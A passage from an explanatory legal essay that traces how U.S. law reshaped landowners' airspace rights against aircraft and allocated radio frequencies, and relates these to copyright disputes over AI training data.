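# How law changed property rights for aircraft, broadcasting and photocopying, and what that suggests for AI training data

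## Property, copyright and the ways a dispute over new technology can end

A property right lets its owner stop other people from doing particular things with an asset such as a piece of land, a book or a song. Sometimes a new machine makes one of those things routine. Aircraft cross the land of thousands of strangers on a single trip, an office photocopier reproduces a journal article in a minute, and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models copy books and web pages by the million to train them. Since the early twentieth century, American courts and legislatures have repeatedly had to decide who gives way and who pays in such disputes. They have not always reached the same answer or settled the matter equally quickly.

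### What the owner can forbid

Disputes over land involve a few old legal terms. A trespass is an entry onto someone's land without permission, and the owner can sue over it without showing any damage. A nuisance is an activity, usually on other land, that interferes unreasonably with the owner's use of the property, as smoke or noise can. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A taking is the government's seizure or destruction of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires payment. If every overflight is a trespass, a farmer who has suffered no harm can ground an airline, whereas under nuisance law the farmer has to show that the planes do real damage.

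Copyright owners have a different set of rights. Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives them the exclusive rights to reproduce a work in copies, to prepare derivative works from it (such as a translation or film version), to distribute copies to the public, and to perform or display the work publicly. In 1995 Congress added a right over digital audio transmissions of sound recordings. Anyone who does any of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless an exception applies.

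The broadest exception is fair use. Judges developed it case by case, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1976. A fair use is no infringement at all, so the user needs no permission and owes no money. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a court that has to decide whether a use is fair must consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
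2. the nature of the copyrighted work (courts generally protect a novel more strongly than a table of facts);
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was, in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the work's potential market or its value, which lawyers call market harm.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, without a formula. Under the purpose factor, they look mainly for transformative use, meaning copying for a purpose or character different from the original's. New expression alone is not enough, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which bases this on a 2023 Supreme Court case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol made from a photograph. The Warhol foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, and the Court held that this use served substantially the same purpose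 as the photograph. In *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson reviewed the technology disputes since the 1970s and expects market harm to decide most of the lawsuits over generative AI.

Congress deliberately kept the fair use test loose. The House committee behind the 1976 act wrote that it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute" while technology was changing fast, and it left judges to adapt the test to each case. The drawback is that the user of a new machine often cannot know whether the use is lawful until a court rules.

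### Veto or price

The standard terms for the possible outcomes come from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which brought property law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as careless accidents) into one framework and applied it to pollution and crime. The article separates two decisions that a legal system has to make. The first is who wins, for instance whether a factory may emit smoke or its neighbor may have clean air. The second is how to protect the winner's entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the winner accepts, and the winner can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement without consent if they pay a price that a court, legislature or agency sets, even if the owner would have asked for more. A third category, inalienability, covers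 things that the law forbids people to sell at all. Carol Rose's *The shadow of 'The Cathedral'* calls the distinction between property rules and liability rules the article's most famous legacy.

Calabresi and Melamed used an imaginary tract called Guidacres to show why a liability rule can be useful even when owners and users can bargain. Guidacres is divided into 1,000 equal parcels, each with a different owner who values it at $8,000, or $8 million in all. A nearby town of 100,000 citizens wants a park there, and each citizen would pay $100, or $10 million in all. A sale could therefore produce a gain of $2 million for the two sides to share. It may still never happen, because the town needs every parcel and each owner has a reason to hold out for more of that gain. If the owners demand more than $10,000 each on average, the sale fails. Citizens may likewise be tempted to understate what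 the park is worth to them and let others pay for it. Eminent domain, a liability rule that lets the government buy land by force at an assessed price, prevents owners from holding out, and a tax prevents citizens from freeloading.

The town gives up accuracy, because no assessor can tell whether an owner who says that a parcel is worth $12,000 is bluffing or simply loves the place. For this reason Calabresi and Melamed did not want liability rules everywhere. A thief who offers to pay market value afterward has not shown that the goods were worth more to the thief than to the owner, and could have asked first. A motorist, by contrast, cannot negotiate in advance with every pedestrian on the route. In many of the later articles that *Optional Law in Property* discusses, economists of law dispute the other half of the argument, that property rules are more efficient when bargaining is easy.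 Some property scholars have replied that the examples in those articles are not property law at all.

The builder of an airport is in roughly the position of the town, because it needs the air over every parcel at the end of the runway. AI training fits this pattern less well. Stability AI told the Copyright Office that it had trained its image model Stable Diffusion on two billion pairs of images and captions, and nobody can sign that many contracts individually. But the model did not need any particular picture. Researchers at Cornell trained a rival, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million images whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licenses, which let the public reuse a work on stated terms. They reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 from a small fraction of the data. Image models of 2023 may be a poor guide to the largest language models, but the owner of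 one photograph seems to have almost no power to hold out. The main obstacle is the cost of finding and paying so many owners, which an organization that licenses whole catalogs at once could reduce. The case for replacing the veto with a price is therefore weaker for training data than for Guidacres, though it still has some force.

### Four endings

A dispute over a new machine can end in one of four ways:

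- The owner keeps a veto. Users must buy permission on the owner's terms or stop.
- The owner collects a price. The use goes ahead without consent, and a court, statute or agency sets the payment. It may take the form of damages, of a compulsory license (a statutory permission to use works at a regulated rate) or of compensation for a taking, which the Supreme Court held in 1946 that the government owed to a farmer named Causby for low military flights over his land.
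- The owner gets nothing, because the use is lawful and free. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony v. Universal Studios* decision of 1984, the film studios obtained neither an injunction against home videotape recorders nor a royalty on their sale.
- The state takes over the resource and hands out permission itself, as Congress did with radio frequencies.

The veto, the price and the free use correspond to the three traditional legal responses to a polluting factory: an injunction, damages only, or a finding of no nuisance. Calabresi and Melamed added a fourth rule, unrelated to state ownership, under which the neighbors may stop the smoke but must compensate the factory. They thought it could suit a case where a factory with low-paid workers pollutes a rich district, since the rich would pay for their own clean air. Courts can seldom impose this rule, because a judge would have to work out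 how much each neighbor gained and charge each one accordingly.

Even if a court rules that the owner's right covers the new use, it may refuse an injunction and award only money. In copyright, a finding of fair use leaves the owner with nothing, and otherwise the remedy mostly determines whether the owner can stop the use or only be paid for it. One dispute can also end in several ways at once, with different rules for different users. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that the same house is protected by a property rule against a private buyer, who needs the owner's consent, but only by a liability rule against the government, which can take the house if it pays compensation.

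### Why copyright is not land

A landowner's rights come mostly from the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and they attach to a physical thing with boundaries. Judges could narrow those rights when aircraft arrived because judges had made the rules, while a legislature that narrows them may owe compensation for a taking. Copyright, by contrast, comes from Congress. In the videotape case, the U.S. Supreme Court called its protection "wholly statutory" and reasoned that judges should be cautious about the scope of these rights where Congress has not given clear direction. The 1976 act set out broad rights first and then limited them in twelve sections. Congress has since raised the number to sixteen, and several of these sections are compulsory licenses.

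A court that faces a new copying machine has a defensible reason to do little and wait for Congress. But Congress also asked judges to adapt the fair-use doctrine to new technology, so a judge can find authority for either approach.

The harm also differs. Low flights can make land unusable for farming, and a court can inspect the damage. A copy leaves the original unchanged, so the author's loss, if there is one, consists of lost sales or license fees, which a court has to estimate.

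### The copying inside an AI model

Training data are the works that a developer copies and processes to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. The Copyright Office's 2025 report is the fullest official account of that copying. The office issued it as a "pre-publication version", and the administration removed the head of the office the next day, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. The report does not bind any court, but its breakdown of the process is useful even to readers who disagree with its legal conclusions.

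Developers first collect training data by scraping web pages or taking them from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. They also license some material and download ready-made datasets. One widely used dataset, the Pile, included 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing source. Each download is a copy, and the owners of publicly available material have not necessarily agreed to the copying.

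Developers make more copies of training data as they prepare and store it. They filter out junk, remove page elements such as "next" buttons and sometimes the author's name, convert formats and merge collections. Major developers often keep the results for later models. The Copyright Office concluded that collecting and curating the data clearly involves the right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute this.

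Processing is the training itself. Software feeds the works to the model in batches. For a passage of text, the model estimates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software compares the estimate with what the author wrote and adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely next time. Each batch stays in memory only briefly. Under the statute, a copy must last for "more than transitory duration", and a federal appeals court held in 2008 that a buffer that kept each fragment of a television program for 1.2 seconds did not qualify. This may matter little for AI, since the developer has already made longer-lasting copies.

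It is harder to say whether the finished weights contain the works used in training. Some models can reproduce passages or images from their training data, an ability known as memorization. The Copyright Office reasoned that if a model returns a near-identical portrait when a user types only the sitter's name, the portrait must exist in the weights in some form. If so, copying the weights may infringe copyright, even when the person who copies them had no part in the training. The advocacy group Public Knowledge countered that the weights of Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000. The weights are therefore too small to store the whole training set, but they could still store a few works, whose owners could sue.

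The last step is producing outputs. Users have obtained near-exact film stills, well-known characters and passages of news stories, and the Copyright Office thought that such outputs likely infringe. Many products also copy at this stage through retrieval, looking up documents when a user asks a question and passing their text to the model. News publishers are particularly worried about retrieval.

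A court could judge these steps separately or together. The Supreme Court has held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, and the Copyright Office accordingly wanted different uses considered separately. It added that the overall use also matters, because nobody compiles a dataset for its own sake. The music company Rightsify argued that only the end purpose should count. If a court judges the steps separately, a developer could win on processing and still lose on how it obtained the books or on what its model outputs.

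### Measuring how long a dispute lasts

A dispute over new technology rarely ends on a clear date. The most workable endpoint is the statute, high-court ruling or industry-wide license after which people stopped litigating the central question. Arguments over rates and unusual cases can continue for decades without reopening that question.

The time a dispute took to reach a durable rule can usefully be measured from three starting points. The time from first commercial use covers the whole period in which owners and users lived without a settled answer, including any years before somebody sued. The time from the first lawsuit shows how long the legal system took to settle the question once it was in court. The time from the first high-court ruling, which in American disputes means the Supreme Court, shows whether that ruling settled the dispute. It is zero when the Court's own answer lasted,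 and it runs to years when Congress or the industry had to resolve the matter later. This last measure does not apply to disputes that ended without reaching the high court.

All of these measures are still incomplete for AI training. Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020 over material used to train a search tool. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. According to the legal news service Law360, in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Six years after the lawsuit began, the period measured from a high-court ruling has not yet begun.

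## Aircraft and the landowner's sky, 1903 to 1962

When the Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903, the rule in American law books was still that a landowner owned everything above the land, without limit. Read literally, that rule made any long flight a series of trespasses. Over the next four decades, courts and legislatures abandoned the literal reading, but only for flights at high altitude. People who lived just past the end of a runway kept a right to payment, and the Supreme Court did not settle who had to pay them until 1962.

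### Goshawks, eaves and balloons

The ad coelum doctrine takes its name from a Latin maxim, *cujus est solum, ejus est usque ad coelum*, meaning that whoever owns the soil owns up to the sky. The English jurist Edward Coke brought it into the common law in the early seventeenth century, when he wrote that land reaches upward "even up to heaven". Judge George Hahn of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio traced the maxim's origins in *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1930), a suit by two landowners against a new airport, and the support for it turned out to be weak. The words came from Accursius, a commentator on Roman law who worked in Bologna around 1200 and was discussing whether a building could overhang a tomb. Coke had cited three old cases, which concerned the ownership of six young goshawks, the theft of some title deeds, and the herons and shovelers that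 nested in the Bishop of London's trees. William Blackstone nevertheless repeated the maxim in his *Commentaries* in the 1760s, and generations of American lawyers learned it there.

Judges applied the rule that landowners own the space above their land to things that crossed a boundary close to the ground. English owners won cases over dripping eaves and cornices, and in 1874 over a horse that had kicked another horse through an iron fence. American courts ruled that it was a legal wrong to reach an arm over a neighbor's land, shoot across it, or hang a telephone wire 20 to 30 feet above it.

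By the same reasoning, a harmless flight at 3,000 feet was a trespass, and an airline flying from New York to San Francisco would have needed the consent of every landowner along the route. This is the holdout problem of Guidacres on a much larger scale. The English judge Lord Ellenborough had noticed the difficulty in 1815, when he reasoned that if a board overhanging a garden was a trespass, a balloonist was liable to the occupier of every field he flew over.

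Some American lawyers at first argued that the government could open the air only by eminent domain, in effect by buying a right of way over every parcel. Most soon came to accept that landowners had no exclusive right to the upper air. Hahn gave a good reason for this view: a maxim is law only so far as courts have applied it, and no court had applied this one at the heights where planes normally fly. Hahn also quoted an article by Hiram Jome, who thought that the *caelum* of good Latin began just above the treetops. Virgil described a derrick as tall as the *caelum*, and it probably reached no higher than 100 feet. If Jome was right, landowners owned the air only up to about the height where planes began to fly.

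### Statutes that took flying for granted

Massachusetts regulated aircraft as early as 1913, and in 1920 the British Parliament barred suits for trespass or nuisance over flights at a reasonable height. Many American states worked from a 1922 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to adopt. The Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform State Laws for Aeronautics*, approved in March 1923, shows the compromise in the model. Under it, landowners own the space above their land, subject to a right of flight. Flight is lawful unless it is so low that it interferes with the owner's "then existing use" of the land or the space, or it endangers people or property below. The aircraft's owner is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground caused by the aircraft or anything that falls from it, whether or not the owner was careless,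 unless the victim's own negligence contributed. Lawyers usually call this strict liability. The victim also gets a lien on the aircraft, a claim against the machine itself.

Landowners thus gave up the power to forbid flights and received something like free insurance against crashes. The words "then existing use" also narrowed their rights a little, because a landowner who only planned to build a tower had no grounds for complaint yet.

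Congress followed with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which created a public right of air navigation through "navigable airspace", defined as the air above the minimum safe altitudes that the Secretary of Commerce prescribed. The Secretary set them at 1,000 feet over the congested parts of towns and 500 feet elsewhere, except during takeoff and landing. Landowners received no payment. Some commentators objected that a legislature cannot abolish a property right by declaration, so landowners either had never owned the high air or were due compensation. The judges who considered this objection in the 1930s mostly concluded that landowners had never owned it.

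The legal historian Stuart Banner argues in *Who Owns the Sky?* (2008) that custom changed before legal doctrine did, since planes had been crossing private land for years before judges had to decide whether they could. Early rulings support this. In 1930 the highest court of Massachusetts said the aviation statutes recognized air navigation "as an established condition" and had not created it. But custom had settled only the question of high flight. Most runways in the late 1920s were new, so people had not yet grown used to living at the end of one.

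### Neighbors against airports

The plaintiffs in the leading early cases therefore owned land beside airports. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Harry Worcester Smith & another vs. New England Aircraft Company, Incorporated* (1930), the plaintiffs owned Lordvale, a mostly wooded country estate of about 270 acres next to a private airfield. One company made about 400 flights from the field between May and mid-July 1928. Planes taking off and landing crossed the edge of the estate as low as 100 feet, but they rarely flew below 500 feet near the house.

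The court was willing to assume that the plaintiffs owned the air at all reasonable heights, but it still upheld the 500-foot rule as an exercise of the police power, the state's general authority to regulate for the public welfare without paying compensation. The closest precedents concerned railroads, whose neighbors had to put up with noise, smoke and vibration once the legislature had authorized the line. The court held that the flights at 100 feet were trespasses, because trees and buildings can reach that height and the owners might one day want to use it. Air navigation, Chief Justice Rugg wrote, "cannot rightly levy toll upon the legal rights of others". The court still refused an injunction because the planes flew low only over unused brush and woods and the plaintiffs had shown no damage. A claim for money would therefore have brought them a nominal sum at most.

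A home on the land was decisive in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Mary C. Burnham & others vs. Beverly Airways, Inc., & others* (1942), where planes flew below the state's minimum altitude over a house and its cultivated grounds. The judges did not think the flights would trouble a normal person enough to be a nuisance, but they held that the flights were trespasses and issued an injunction against them, except for emergency landings.

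The Swetland family owned a 135-acre country estate in Richmond Heights, Ohio, near Cleveland. In May 1929 an aviation company bought 272 acres across the road. The family responded unusually fast, protesting in writing before the company had recorded its deeds and suing on June 1. Judge Hahn refused to close the airport and told the family that they "must now yield to change and progress of the times". But he barred the company from flying over their land below 500 feet, letting dust blow onto it, or dropping advertising circulars on it. Time's *Sky the Limit?* reported that the ruling mattered a great deal to airport operators because the 500-foot limit applied even to takeoffs and landings.

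Both sides appealed, and in *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1932) the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states, divided the air into two layers. Landowners control the lower layer, which they may reasonably expect to occupy themselves, but in the upper layer they can complain only of a nuisance. The court would not fix the boundary in feet, and it did not think the government's 500-foot rule settled the matter. It held that high flight was not trespass but that the airport itself was a nuisance. The airport would have bright lights at night and a flying school whose students could each make 20 takeoffs and landings an hour, and the Swetlands' property had already lost about $65,000 in value. The company had gone ahead after a warning, and it had another site just as close to Cleveland. The court ordered it not to operate the airport at that location,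 so the Swetlands stopped the airport under ordinary nuisance law even though their claim to own the upper air had failed.

Judge Hickenlooper agreed with the result but objected to the majority's suggestion that frequent low flights could add up to a trespass even if a single one was lawful. He reasoned that if one flight is not a trespass, a series of them cannot be one. His point is fair, and nobody has really answered it. The test that the Supreme Court adopted in 1946 also depends on how many planes fly over.

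In *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936), the Ninth Circuit rejected the old ad coelum maxim outright. The plaintiffs owned 72½ acres in Burbank, California, and claimed the air up to at least 150 feet, arguing that they might reasonably expect to use it some day. They alleged that airliners crossed below 100 feet and came within 5 feet of the ground at one end of the property, and they asked for injunctions against two airlines and $90,000 from each. The court wrote that the doctrine "is not the law, and that it never was the law". It held that landowners own the air they actually use in connection with their land, for as long as they use it, and that the rest "belongs to the world". The plaintiffs lost, with one judge dissenting, because they had alleged no actual harm to their use of the land. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

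Under the Massachusetts ruling, the owner of a vacant lot beside an airport could claim that low flights were a trespass, because a building might one day stand there. In California, under *Hinman*, the same owner had no claim until the flights did actual harm, and so bore much of the risk that the lot would become hard to develop. Judges in both places agreed that planes at cruising height did not need the landowner's permission.

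### The Causbys' chickens

In 1934 Thomas and Tinie Causby bought 2.8 acres near a small airfield outside Greensboro, North Carolina. They lived there and raised chickens, and private planes bothered them only a little. In 1942 the federal government leased the use of the field, and Army and Navy bombers, transports and fighters began to land there. The approved glide path to one runway crossed the farm 83 feet above the ground, which was 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Pilots used that runway for only 4 percent of takeoffs and 7 percent of landings, depending on the wind, but their planes blew old leaves off the trees and lit up the farm at night. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as six to ten in a day and about 150 in all. The Causbys slept badly and gave up the chicken business.

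The Causbys could have sued a private airline for an injunction and damages. They could seek neither from the United States, because the government had not consented to such suits in the Court of Claims, the federal court that heard money claims against it. They therefore relied on the Constitution and argued that the flights had taken their property. In *Causby v. United States* (1945), the Court of Claims agreed that the government had taken an easement, meaning a right to use someone else's land for a limited purpose, in this case flying over it. The court awarded $2,000, which covered the land's special value as a chicken farm but not the lost business as such. Judge Madden dissented. He thought that chickens get used to things, as they had got used to tractors, and he calculated that the award came to half the value of the whole property, for a lease that would end soon after the war.

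The U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Causby* in May 1946. Government lawyers argued that Congress had made the air public, that no plane had touched the farm, and that landowners do not own air they have never built in. Justice William O. Douglas accepted the general premise. In an often-quoted passage, he wrote that the ad coelum doctrine "has no place in the modern world" because it would expose the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits, and that "common sense revolts at the idea".

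The rest of the opinion favored the farmers. The government's lawyers had conceded that flights which made land uninhabitable would be a taking, and Douglas saw no good reason to treat a partial loss differently. Without control of the air just above the ground, an owner could not build, plant trees or even run a fence. Douglas reasoned that an elevated railway 83 feet over the farm would clearly be a partial taking even if none of its supports stood on the land, and that frequent bomber flights at the same height had much the same effect. The statute did not help the government either, because navigable airspace began at the minimum safe altitudes, which ran from 300 to 1,000 feet depending on the aircraft and the conditions. The glide path was a rule about how to land, and nobody had set 83 feet as a minimum safe altitude.

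The Court held that flights over private land are a taking only when they are so low and frequent that they are "a direct and immediate interference" with the owner's use of it. Douglas declined to say exactly where the owner's air ends. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, not on the flights' value to the government. The ruling did not necessarily help neighbors beside the flight path, because the Court distinguished an earlier case in which people living along a railroad recovered nothing for its ordinary noise and smoke.

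The justices had expected a narrower opinion, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?*, which quotes Banner's description of Douglas as "better known for speed than for meticulousness". Douglas could have limited the taking to the land, but he extended it to the air above, which gave landowners a constitutional claim to part of the airspace over their property.

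Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* records a vote of 5 to 2, with Justice Harold Burton joining Justice Hugo Black in dissent. Black thought the noise and glare the Causbys suffered were at most an ordinary civil wrong, for which the government had not agreed to be sued. He argued that nobody would seriously claim that noisy cars take possession of the houses along a highway. His larger worry was that courts would decide a matter Congress had given to an expert agency. Congress had put navigable airspace under that agency, and Black read its reports as showing that it meant the agency's power to cover landings too. If courts turned the neighbors' complaints into constitutional rights, Congress could not later adjust those rights as planes grew bigger and louder.

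The Supreme Court ruled for the Causbys on the principle, but it set aside their $2,000 award and sent the case back because the Court of Claims had not found whether the easement was permanent or temporary. The government had abandoned the easement by the time the Court of Claims decided *Causby v. United States* (1948). That decision cut the award to $1,435, this time including compensation for the dead chickens, plus 4 percent a year from June 1, 1942. With simple interest, the total was about $1,750 by the date of the judgment.

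The court set the easement at 83 to 365 feet. The upper limit was the 300-foot minimum altitude plus the height of a 65-foot tree. Above it, the government could fly without paying. The court admitted that these flights would keep the Causbys from building a skyscraper, but said there was only the remotest chance that anyone would want one on a chicken farm outside Greensboro. A site where a tall building was a real prospect would be a different problem.

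High airspace became public, and landowners received no compensation for it. Low airspace remained private property, but only a liability rule protected its owners against the government. The government could use the airspace without their consent, but had to compensate them.

### The bill for the runway

Identifying the responsible party was easy in *Causby* because the government owned the planes. At a civilian airport, airlines fly the planes, a local authority runs the field and federal officials prescribe the flight paths. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which of them owed the landowner compensation.

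The Griggs house stood 3,250 feet from the end of a runway at the Greater Pittsburgh Airport. The bottom of the approach path cleared the chimney by 11.36 feet. Planes taking off passed 30 to 300 feet above the house and sounded like a riveting machine. Plaster sometimes fell from the ceilings, and the family could not sleep even with earplugs and sleeping pills. A spokesman for the pilots admitted that after an engine failure they would have no choice but to crash into the house. The family moved out. A local board put the damages at $12,690, but Pennsylvania's highest court held that the county had not taken the air over the house, even if someone else had.

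The Supreme Court reversed. Douglas, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the county had chosen the site, the runways and their direction, so it had to acquire the air easements for the flight approaches, just as a county that builds a bridge has to acquire the land for its approaches. Federal grants could cover 50 to 75 percent of an airport's approved costs, including air easements. The airlines, which leased use of the field, owed the family nothing directly.

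Black dissented again, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had been in the *Causby* majority. Black now accepted that a taking had occurred, but thought the federal government should pay for it. Federal officials approved the approach plan and controlled every landing, and the flights served the whole country. Black considered it unjust to make the people of one county pay. The argument has some force, but holding the county liable had a practical advantage, because the county was the party that could have bought more land or pointed the runway elsewhere.

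Congress had tried to move the boundary in 1958 by redefining navigable airspace to include the air that planes need to take off and land safely. This removed the gap in the statute that Douglas had relied on in 1946. Congress could open the low air to planes, but under the majority's ruling in *Griggs*, somebody still had to compensate the family underneath. Black had feared roughly this constitutional rigidity in 1946, but it does not seem to have done much harm to aviation, since cities went on building airports and lengthening runways.

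### The crash guarantee fades

Landowners gained less from the other half of the 1922 compromise, strict liability for damage on the ground. Over twenty states adopted the model law in whole or in part, and at least ten of them included that rule, according to the federal district court in New Jersey in *Prentiss v. Nat'l Airlines, Inc* (1953). The case arose after three airliners crashed in Elizabeth, New Jersey, within two months in the winter of 1951 to 1952. The airlines blamed, among other things, bad directions from federal controllers, and argued that it was unconstitutional to make them pay without fault.

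Judge Hartshorne upheld the statute. Like workers' compensation laws for factories, it put the cost of the industry's dangers on the industry, rather than on people who had never chosen to be involved in flying. Without it, most victims would have collected nothing, because they could seldom prove why a plane had crashed. The legal scholar John Wigmore had found that plaintiffs could produce evidence of the real cause in fewer than 20 percent of accidents. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the common law, classed aviation as "ultrahazardous" at the time, alongside blasting and the storage of dynamite. When the commissioners withdrew the model law in 1938, they replaced it with a draft that also imposed liability without fault.

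Strict liability lost ground later, as flying got safer and the comparison with dynamite stopped convincing people. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a case about a plane that came down on a garage in Seattle, the Washington Supreme Court refused to impose it, though the American Law Institute still recommended it. The court observed that most states by then required proof of negligence. A few statutes survive. Hawaii's *Uniform Aeronautics Act (Modified)*, for example, keeps a section on damage on land in the same place as the 1922 model. Elsewhere, people harmed by a falling plane generally have to show that somebody was careless, much like the victims of a car crash. Legislatures and state judges could withdraw strict liability because they had created it, but they could not withdraw the compensation for low flights, which rests on the Constitution.

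### Lessig's parable

Many people outside aviation law know the Causbys from *Free Culture* (2004) by Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and a founder of Creative Commons. Lessig opens the book with the farm, the bombers and the dead chickens, and describes how Douglas erased centuries of property law in a single paragraph. He thinks a healthy legal system treats an old right this way when a new technology has made it absurd. He adds that this tends to happen only when nobody powerful opposes the change, and the Causbys were farmers. Owners of film and music copyrights are powerful, and Lessig argues that they have used the law to protect themselves against the internet, at the expense of everyone who wants to build on older work.

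The parable is right about the upper air. Landowners lost, without compensation, a rule that would have let any of them stop a transcontinental flight, and hardly anyone has missed it. But the Causbys complained about bombers 67 feet above their roof, and they won, though the award was small. An endnote in *Free Culture* notes that the Court thought there could be a taking, but the main text has the farmers simply losing to common sense. The Swetlands do not fit the parable either. They were well-off people with a country estate who sued an aviation company at the height of the enthusiasm for flying and got its airport shut down.

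Including the award would make the parable less useful to either side in a copyright dispute, because each could find support in Douglas's opinion. A company that copies works without permission could compare itself to the airliner at 10,000 feet, which takes nothing that anybody below was using. An author whose sales collapse because of the copying could compare it to the flights on the glide path, which the government had to pay for even in wartime. The judges in *Causby* also had a physical measurement to use, the height of the tallest tree, which a copyright court would not have.

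## Radio stations and the ownership of frequencies, 1912 to 1934

The landowner's claim to the sky was centuries old when aircraft arrived. Radio frequencies had no earlier owners, because nobody could use one before there were transmitters, so this dispute was about whether private ownership would begin at all. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ruled that a station could keep rivals off a frequency because it had used the frequency first. Three weeks later Congress began to make broadcasters sign away any such claim. The rule it settled on is still in force: a station may use a frequency under a federal license but cannot own it. (Music publishers had a separate dispute with the same stations, over copyright in the songs they played.)

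### Two stations on one frequency

A broadcasting station of the 1920s transmitted a carrier wave at a steady frequency and varied the wave's strength to match the sound of the program. A receiver picks up waves from many stations at once and separates them only by frequency. Engineers considered 10 kilocycles (10,000 cycles a second, now called 10 kilohertz) the smallest workable gap between stations, which left room for 96 channels in the broadcast band. People also identified stations by wavelength in meters, which gets shorter as the frequency rises.

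In *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.* (1929), Judge James Wilkerson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained how stations interfere with each other when their frequencies are too close. Their carrier waves combine in the receiver and produce a whistle, known as heterodyne interference, whose pitch is the difference between the two frequencies. Listeners may also hear both programs at once, or the stronger program may drown out the weaker one.

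Placing stations on the same frequency far apart prevents less interference than one might expect. A station's carrier wave travels far beyond the area where the station gives good service, and there it is too weak to deliver a program but strong enough to interfere with another station's. On an ordinary evening, a 5,000-watt station could at times ruin its channel across the whole United States. Even a 50-watt station, the weakest the government licensed, would almost certainly cause interference beyond its own state. A powerful station alone on a channel might serve about 500,000 square miles, but adding a second station would cut the area to 17,000 or 18,000.

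A second station on the same frequency can ruin nearly all of the first station's broadcasts, whereas high flights did not stop anyone below from farming, and copying a book does not take it from its author. Free use by everyone was therefore never workable for radio, and someone had to have the power to exclude others from a frequency.

### A license for everyone who asked

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 for wireless telegraphy, partly to carry out an international treaty. The act required every operator to have a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor (soon just the Secretary of Commerce), reserved the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 meters for the government, and gave distress signals priority. It did not give the Secretary power to turn an applicant down. The House committee behind the act had compared the licenses to the papers that the government issued to some 25,000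 merchant ships. The Secretary's lack of power to refuse a license caused little trouble while there were more frequencies than stations.

The Intercity Radio Company had run a telegraph business between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its license expired in November 1921, Herbert Hoover, who had become Secretary of Commerce that year, refused to issue a new one because he could not find a wavelength that would avoid interference with government and private stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the D.C. Circuit ordered him to issue the license. The court reasoned that Congress had meant to reduce interference and had not expected to prevent it. The Secretary had to assign a wavelength, but he could choose the one that would cause the least interference.

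Broadcasting had meanwhile begun and was growing quickly. The standard account is in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S* (*NBC v. United States*). There were several hundred stations by 1923, and Hoover at first put all of them on two frequencies, 750 and 833 kilocycles. He later assigned each station its own frequency in a wider band, and when the band filled up, he limited stations' power and hours so that they could share frequencies. By November 1925 almost 600 stations were operating, every channel had at least one, and there were 175 more applicants. A national conference of the industry opposed squeezing in more stations and asked Congress to act.

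A dispute over one of those time-sharing arrangements led to the system's collapse. Hoover's department had licensed the Zenith Radio Corporation, near Chicago, to broadcast only from 10 p.m. to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith moved to a wavelength that its license did not allow and broadcast when it liked. The government prosecuted, and in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found for the company. He reasoned that Congress had put the regulations into the act itself and had given the Secretary no power to add to them. If the act did let the Secretary divide up the hours, it gave no standard for doing so, which raised a constitutional problem. He also reasoned that a court could not stretch an ambiguous criminal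 statute to convict somebody.

The acting Attorney General, William Donovan, reached the same conclusion on July 8, 1926. The next day Hoover announced that he would stop trying to regulate radio and urged stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months. They used any frequency they liked, and existing stations changed frequency and raised their power at will. Justice Felix Frankfurter later wrote in the *NBC* opinion that nobody could be heard because everybody was on the air.

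### The Chicago Tribune's wavelength

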